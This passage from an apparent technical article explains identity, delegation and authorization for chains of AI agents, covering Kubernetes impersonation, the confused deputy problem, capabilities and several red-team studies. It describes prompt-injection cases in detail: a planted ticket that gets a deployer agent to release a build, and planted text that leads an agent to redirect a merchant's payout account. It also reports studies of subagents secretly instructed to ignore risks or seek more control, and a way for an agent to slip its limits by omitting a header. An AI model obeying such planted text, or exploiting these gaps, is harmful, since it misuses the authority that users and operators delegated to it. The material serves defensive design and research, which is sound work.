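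Work on chains that span organisations is further along. An IETF working group has a draft on carrying identity from one organisation to another, and IETF (2026) invited final comments on it until 11 May.

### Impersonation headers in Kubernetes

Kubernetes lets one caller act as another through a header. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, when a gateway sends a request with the header `Impersonate-User: jane`, the server first authenticates the gateway and checks that its role allows impersonation. It then replaces the gateway's identity with Jane's and applies her permissions.

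The header is only a claim, but the server accepts it only from a caller with a proven identity and permission to use it. A role can also restrict who the caller may impersonate:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["users"]
  verbs: ["impersonate"]
  resourceNames: ["jane"]
```

A gateway with this role can act only as Jane, but it can do everything she can. The audit log records both the gateway and Jane, so investigators can still tell that Jane didn't send the request herself.

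A newer feature, constrained impersonation, also restricts what the gateway can do while impersonating someone. It is still in beta in version 1.36, the first version to turn it on by default. The gateway needs one permission to impersonate Jane and another for each kind of action it performs as her, such as listing containers. Jane must be allowed to perform the action too.

An operator can undo this protection by leaving an old role in place. If the new checks fail, the server falls back to the old `impersonate` permission, which has no limit on actions.

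The new permissions can also combine in a way that operators may not expect. Kubernetes' design document *Constrained Impersonation* (2025) explains that the server checks the person and the action separately. A gateway that may list containers as Jane and create secrets as Omar may therefore also create secrets as Jane, if she has that right herself. The designers accept this because it is still much safer than unrestricted impersonation. Token exchange has a similar problem, since a client that asks for several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every service.

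Tailscale's *Configure Kubernetes RBAC for the API server proxy* describes a gateway for its private networks. The gateway sets Kubernetes impersonation headers from the identity that the network has established for the caller. The caller still has only the permissions that Kubernetes grants to that identity.

Impersonation can weaken rules aimed at agents. Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation headers so that Kubernetes applies the human's permissions, but his rule against deleting programs applies only if the request's username belongs to an agent. Once the server replaces that name with Jane's, the rule presumably no longer matches, and an agent acting as Jane could delete whatever she can. The design document says that impersonation doesn't add the impersonator's identity to the user information available for authorization. An operator who uses both measures should test them together.

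### Taking the overlap of permissions

Let U be what the user may do, A what the current agent may do and R what the resource allows on this route. The effective permissions should be

$$E = U \cap A \cap R$$

For example:

| Action | Jane (U) | Research agent (A) | Database (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read customer records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read salaries | Yes | No | Yes |
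| Delete tickets | Yes | Yes | No |

Reading tickets is the only action in all three sets. If the database ignores Jane's permissions, she can use the agent to read customer records she isn't allowed to see. If it ignores the agent's permissions, text planted in a ticket could lead the agent to fetch salaries, which Jane may read but never meant to let the agent access. If it ignores its own rule against deletion, the agent could destroy tickets the database's owner wanted to protect from every agent.

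TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for agents, documents a beta feature that checks the user and the agent together. Each request contains the user's token and, in a separate header, the token of the agent making the call. In TrueFoundry's example, a research agent needs access to the ticket server and separate permission to act for the user, Jane, and it inherits neither from the planner agent.

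But the agent's header is optional. A request without it gets the user's permissions alone, which TrueFoundry presents as a way to adopt the feature gradually. An agent that holds Jane's token could apparently escape its own limits by leaving the header out, and in the example it could then read salaries. An operator can prevent this by making the header compulsory for agents, or by having the gateway identify the agent from its connection.

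The feature also doesn't change how the gateway logs in to the ticket server. TrueFoundry says that the server enforces Jane's permissions, but it can do so only if the gateway uses a credential that represents Jane. If the gateway uses a shared API key, which the documentation also permits, the ticket server has no proof of who she is.

The planner's permissions don't appear in E. If the planner may read only ticket titles, it can still ask the research agent for the full text, as long as Jane may read it. The authorization server could prevent this by limiting each new token to the scopes of the previous one:

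$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cap A_n$$

Here S<sub>n</sub> is the set of scopes in the token for step n, A<sub>n</sub> is what that step's agent may do, and S<sub>0</sub> is what Jane granted. But the planner then needs every permission that a later agent will use, even those it doesn't use itself, which makes a compromised planner more dangerous.

### What changes when the tool checks the proof

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates three relations that are easy to confuse in a chain of agents. Communication determines which agents can deliver messages to each other. Authorization determines whose signatures are enough to approve an action. Execution determines who can request the action and whether the tool checks the approval first. In the paper's example, an agent passes on a message approving a $100 expense claim, but delivering the message doesn't give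 that agent the right to approve the payment.

The tool accepts a proof if it meets three conditions:

- The signatures cover this particular claim and action.
- The proof is recent enough.
- The signers include a group that the policy accepts, such as any two of three managers.

An attacker must compromise as many signers as there are in the smallest acceptable group to get a false claim approved, which means two signers under a two-of-three rule.

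To test the tool's check, Zhu and colleagues gave four models 48 tasks, using 2,688 initial calls. For each model, 240 cases combined a false claim with an invalid proof. They recorded how often the model requested the protected action and how often the tool carried it out:

| Model | Requested | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
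| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected, because the researchers programmed the tool to reject invalid proofs. The useful result is that this check stopped more than half of the attempts by Nemotron and Llama but had almost nothing to stop with the other two models. The tool refused 257 requests in all. When the researchers then told the models the true situation, they chose a safe action in every case.

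Showing the model a verified identity did not remove the need to check that identity at the tool. In another experiment, on 60 tasks, Claude never chose the protected action on a false claim, whether or not the message displayed a verified source. Llama chose it 98.3% of the time in both conditions. Displaying the source cut Nemotron's rate from 50% to zero, but Nemotron also stopped acting on true claims, so it became more cautious without becoming more accurate. Metadata that granted no authority raised Nemotron's rate on false claims to 83.3%.

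The route mattered mainly when agents along the way could rewrite the message. When the final message was the same, none of 27 comparisons between routes met the researchers' 10-percentage-point threshold for a large effect. When agents could rewrite it, switching from one route to another lowered the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 6.7 points for Llama. In at least 97.5% of cases on one route, a valid proof arrived intact even though the agents could change the text around it.

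The tool can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the claim it supports is true. In a test on Llama with 80 tasks, the tool carried out the false action every time the attacker had compromised enough signers to produce a valid proof, and never when the attacker had compromised too few. The result covers only Llama, which the researchers selected partly because it acted as expected. Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary test of their behaviour.

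The study used only synthetic tasks, and its attempt to test the three relations together failed because of errors in the forwarded messages, so it doesn't show how often these failures occur in real systems.

### Delay and privacy

One objection to carrying identity through a chain is that every step adds work. A chain with four exchanges needs four requests to the authorization server, and constrained impersonation adds two permission checks to each request. Kubernetes' designers acknowledge that the extra checks could burden a busy system, and they plan to reuse recent results for a short time. They give no measured delay, but operators can find it because the Kubernetes server reports how long its impersonation checks take.

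In the closest measurement, Prakash found that delegation in AIP added very little to a task's running time. But in AIP the parent agent signs the token itself, whereas token exchange needs a network request. An agent can reuse a token for several calls until it expires, although a longer lifetime also delays the effect of revoking permission.

The privacy objection is that each receiver learns who took part earlier. The ticket database may belong to another company, which could learn Jane's name and how her employer organises its agents. Jones and colleagues advise including as little data as possible, using a pseudonym where that is enough, and sending tokens only over encrypted connections. Leaving out earlier actors doesn't weaken the database's access decisions, which can't use them anyway, but it does make the database's own log less useful.

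Prasad and colleagues let the receiver see the whole chain, a part that the authorization server selects, or only the current actor. They suggest showing the whole chain for an emergency change to critical infrastructure, part of it for the review of a company merger, and only the current actor for bank payments. The authorization server keeps the full record for later investigation.

A receiver that sees only part of the chain can't check for itself whether an agent it distrusts took part, so it has to rely on the authorization server. The private information is also still stored in a central record of everyone's requests, which an attacker would have good reason to steal.

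## What a correct identity does not prove

A broker can identify every caller correctly and still carry out a harmful request. The connection shows which program sent the request, but not who caused the program to send it. Operating-system designers ran into this problem long before AI agents existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes what he calls a nearly true case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file in its own directory, SYSX. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

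The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the caller, and its rules allowed the compiler to write there. But the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer. It was supposed to use Tymshare's authority for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one a request relied on.

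Hardy considers adding a check to the compiler and finds no good one. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there. Protecting only the billing file wouldn't be enough, because the directory had other sensitive files and would gain more. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

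Tymshare then let programs choose which authority to use for each request. The compiler could open the debugging file with the customer's authority, so an attempt to open the billing file that way would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection, so the fix kept getting more complicated.

Hardy prefers capabilities, which, like those in seL4, both identify something and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. A customer who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass on, and the compiler wouldn't need to check names or work out whose authority applied.

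### Using capabilities and identity together

A capability carries its own permission, so a broker could accept one without checking who sent it. This would be risky with agents, because a capability sent as text is a bearer token, which anyone who obtains it can use.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) adds information to each capability, including its holder's identity, its purpose and the chain of grants it came from. A broker can use this information to catch an agent that passes on more authority than it received, and to refuse a capability after someone has revoked an earlier grant in the chain.

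Hardy was sceptical of mixtures. He writes that some systems added capabilities to their existing mechanisms and sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. A mixture is most dangerous when either mechanism is enough by itself, because an attacker can then use whichever is weaker. A broker can avoid this by requiring both. If k is the capability that arrives on connection c, the broker allows the action only if k is valid and

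$$\mathrm{holder}(k) = \mathrm{id}(c) \quad \text{and} \quad (\mathrm{id}(c),\ \mathrm{action}(k),\ \mathrm{resource}(k)) \in P$$

This rule never allows anything that the permission table P alone would refuse. But operators must maintain two sets of permissions, and Hardy's complaint about complexity still applies. When he last wrote down the old system's rules for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

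Suppose reader asks deployer to release the billing package. If deployer can release a package only with a capability from the requester, the request fails because reader has none to give. This works only if deployer doesn't already hold a capability to release every package. Hardy's compiler was fixed code that would always have used the customer's capability for debugging output. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use, and the text it reads can change that choice. The launcher should therefore give deployer a capability only for the release it is working on.

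### A hostile ticket

Suppose deployer has its usual permission to release any package, and it reads a ticket before starting work. An attacker has planted a sentence in the ticket saying that the billing package is causing an outage and that whoever reads this must release the latest build at once. The model calls `release_software`. Deployer's process opened the connection, its certificate is valid, its token is tied to the right key, and the permission table contains (deployer, release, software). Each check correctly passes, so the broker releases the package.

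Two definitions of the confused deputy treat this case differently. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the attack occurs when the user u who started the task may not access a resource s, but the agent a may:

$$(u, s) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (a, s) \in R$$

where R is the set of permitted pairs. The example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. A broker can stop this by allowing only what both the user and the agent may do. The same rule doesn't help with the ticket if Jane started the task and Jane may release software. The definition in Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, covers both cases, because it asks only whether an attacker's input led a privileged program to misuse its authority.

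Models differ greatly in how often they follow such instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which planted text asked for a forbidden action and presented it as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it, while GPT-4o mini always did. The wording of the planted text also mattered. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the text was crude, but in 45.9% when it made the action look necessary. The tests ran in a sandbox, so these figures count attempts, not actual break-ins, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no margins of error for the group averages.

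Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of LangChain (including LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three restrict which tools or actions an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the particular arguments it supplies. In his demonstration, a fixed model output contained a request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change.

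Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's list. ScopeGate checks that the operator has listed the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values and that any payment is below a limit. For some actions it also requires a key that prevents accidental repeats. In one 40-round test, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal, and all 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. Earlier tests had found a hole. An amount of "not a number" passed the payment limit, because a computer treats any comparison with that value as false. He wrote both the program and its tests, so attacks by other people would be stronger evidence.

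Like the permission table, the list of approved values has to be out of the agent's reach.

For software releases, the broker could accept only builds that have passed their tests and that a person has approved. The hostile ticket could then trigger an approved release at a bad moment, but it could not release an attacker's build. However, someone has to maintain the approvals, and the broker will refuse legitimate releases that nobody has approved yet.

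Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, lists this among the problems that distinguish agents from plain language models. For example, if an agent has permission to read customer records and answer tickets, a hostile ticket could get it to copy the records into its answer. To stop this, the broker would need to label data by its source and restrict where labelled data can go, which would also block some useful answers.

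Chu also warns that a compromised subagent can spread an attacker's aims to agents that trust it. Reader might see the hostile ticket first and tell deployer that the release is urgent. Deployer can verify that the message came from reader, but this doesn't show that reader is passing on its owner's wishes. Deployer's harness could enforce a rule that reader may report problems but not order releases. Without such a rule, deployer's model has to decide whether to act on the message, and the broker receives only a genuine request from deployer.

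### What identity still contributes

Identity limits the damage because it determines which permissions a hijacked agent can use. If the ticket hijacks reader instead of deployer, reader still can't release software.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured this effect in a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker controlled a subagent. When every agent shared one broad bearer token, the subagent could perform all 8,100 actions. When their broker gave it a narrow token tied to its own identity, it could perform 1.5 on average. The size of the difference depends on how large they made the system and how small they made the tasks. More generally, the number of actions the subagent could perform with a narrow token depended on the task and didn't grow with the system.

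They also report that their broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, which they define as the unintended use of real authority. The broker can block such an attack only when the attacker wants something the narrow token doesn't allow. If deployer's task is to release the billing package, and text in a ticket leads it to do so before the tests finish, the token still allows the release and the broker won't block it. The experiments used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

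Identifying agents by connection also makes the log more reliable. After the ticket attack, the log correctly names deployer, so investigators know whose inputs to examine. They still need a record of what deployer read, because the broker's log doesn't show that the instruction came from a ticket.

The operator can also revoke deployer's access without stopping reader. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol, CAEP, that lets an issuer notify services as soon as it withdraws access, so they don't have to wait for a token to expire. But someone has to notice the attack first. A hijacked agent's credentials stay valid, so a service that checks only credentials won't detect the attack. Otsuka and colleagues suggest research into linking credential checks to the detection of unusual behaviour. Linking the two would sometimes cut off an agent doing unusual but legitimate work.

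### When a model reads the proof

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, from September 2026, suggests that showing agents each other's verified identities can make them worse at deciding whom to trust.

The study tested orchestrators, models that divide a task among subagents and decide whose advice to follow. Each orchestrator had four subagents and couldn't change files itself. One subagent had a private instruction to ignore risks, carry out an attack or seek more control, while the other three served the user. In one task, the user asked for more disk space, and an installed cleaning tool contained a script that deleted too much.

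The researchers could change the identity that the orchestrator saw without changing the model behind it. For instance, they could present a subagent as part of the orchestrator's own model family when it wasn't. They used eight orchestrators, two each from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and Minimax families. All eight ran in the harness OpenCode, four also ran in OpenClaw, and four also ran in Pi. The 1,890 tasks produced 27,826 valid runs.

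Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response from 25.9% with true labels to 74.6%. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average.

The researchers then tried three remedies, using only Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the identities, attesting them, and requiring a check before each change to the files. They scored every run from 0 to 100 on eight measures, including missed security risks, poor verification, failure to complete the task, and terminal harm, which is the harm left at the end. Higher scores are worse. Three harnesses and eight measures give 24 pairs to compare.

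Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 pairs. Attesting them improved 11, worsened 12 and left one unchanged. The scores for terminal harm were:

| Harness | No remedy | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised terminal harm in all three harnesses, although the 0.2-point increase in OpenClaw could easily be due to chance. Hiding identities improved most other measures, but it also raised terminal harm in two of the harnesses and increased the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds.

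The attestation confirmed each subagent's provider and model. It didn't cover the private instruction, so the risky subagent received an accurate attestation like the others. A broker would use the attestation only to find a row in its permission table, so an impressive name would make no difference. But an orchestrator reads the attestation alongside the subagent's advice and may take it as a reason to believe the advice.

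*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* attributes the extra harm to added credibility, but the evidence for this is indirect. One of the eight measures scores how far authority follows identity instead of evidence. Attestation raised that score by 1 point in OpenCode and 0.2 points in OpenClaw, and left it unchanged in Pi. If added credibility caused the harm, the score would probably have risen more.

The results also come from one orchestrator, and others may react differently, as Zhu and colleagues' models did in response to a verified source. A language model scored the runs in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, and it agreed fairly well but not perfectly with human experts. The study shows that attestation can fail to help a model choose whom to trust, but not how often attestation does harm. Operators can reasonably send the proof to the broker and show the model a neutral label such as "subagent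 B".

### Copies and changed models

An operator may run a hundred copies of deployer under one name. If one of them releases the wrong package, the log doesn't show which copy did it, and revoking the name stops all hundred.

Otsuka and colleagues warn that someone could also use copies of an agent to inflate votes or reputation scores. This works if the receiver counts requests or connections. If it counts verified names, the copies get one vote in total, unless the attacker can register more names.

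The launcher can give each copy its own name, but this means issuing and tracking many more credentials. Limiting the total number of actions under one name takes less work, but it also slows honest copies. Tying each credential to a protected area of a particular processor makes copying harder, but it requires suitable hardware, and Otsuka and colleagues caution that an attacker can still replicate the protected environment on other machines.

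A name can also stay the same when the agent behind it changes. Suppose the operator moves deployer from a flagship model to a cheaper one. Its account, certificate and permissions don't change. If the averages that Mellafe Zuvic reports carry over, deployer may now follow hostile instructions about three times as often, and the broker can't detect the change.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and the software version in the identity record, so that any change to them invalidates the identity. Each legitimate update then needs a new identity and, ideally, a review of the agent's permissions. An operator who rents a model over the internet can't calculate the hash and has to trust the provider's statement about which model is running. Researchers are also experimenting with deriving a signal from a model's internal state to show that a particular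 model produced a particular output.

The identity record could also include a hash of the system prompt. This would detect an edited prompt, but it suits only agents whose instructions stay fixed. OpenClaw's agents can edit their own instruction files, so their hashes would change with each edit. The hash also wouldn't cover what an agent reads later, such as the ticket that deployer reads an hour afterward.

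### A compromised kernel, broker or issuer

Dantuluri and Sundi state that their broker depends on receiving genuine identities. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in one test, but it accepted a stolen token when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. An attacker who controls the kernel on the deployer's machine can present that identity.

| Component | What its attacker gains | Added measure | Cost |
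|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Every identity on that machine | Run powerful agents on separate machines, and check their software with hardware attestation | More machines, suitable hardware and a list of approved software to maintain |
| Broker | Every permission and credential the broker holds | Use separate brokers for separate systems | More services to secure and configure |
| Issuer | Any name that receivers accept from it | Keep the signing key in secure hardware, and use separate issuers for separate groups of agents | Special hardware, and more trusted keys to distribute and replace |

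Hardware attestation can show that a machine started with approved software, and a protected area of the processor can keep an agent's code and data safe even from the kernel. Neither helps with the hostile ticket because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the hardware will still run a hijacked agent.

The choice of signature affects what an attacker gains by breaking into the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker creates and checks tokens with the same secret, so anyone who steals that secret can make a token for any agent. With public-key signatures, only the issuer needs the private key. An attacker who took over a broker that only checks tokens would not find a key for creating new ones, but could still make the broker skip the check.

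A compromised broker can also falsify its log. To protect entries written before the break-in, the operator can send each entry to another machine and include a hash of the previous entry in each one, so that later changes break the chain. This adds another service to run, and the attacker can still write false entries after the break-in. To find these, investigators have to compare the broker's log with records the attacker doesn't control, such as the ticket system's own list of queries.
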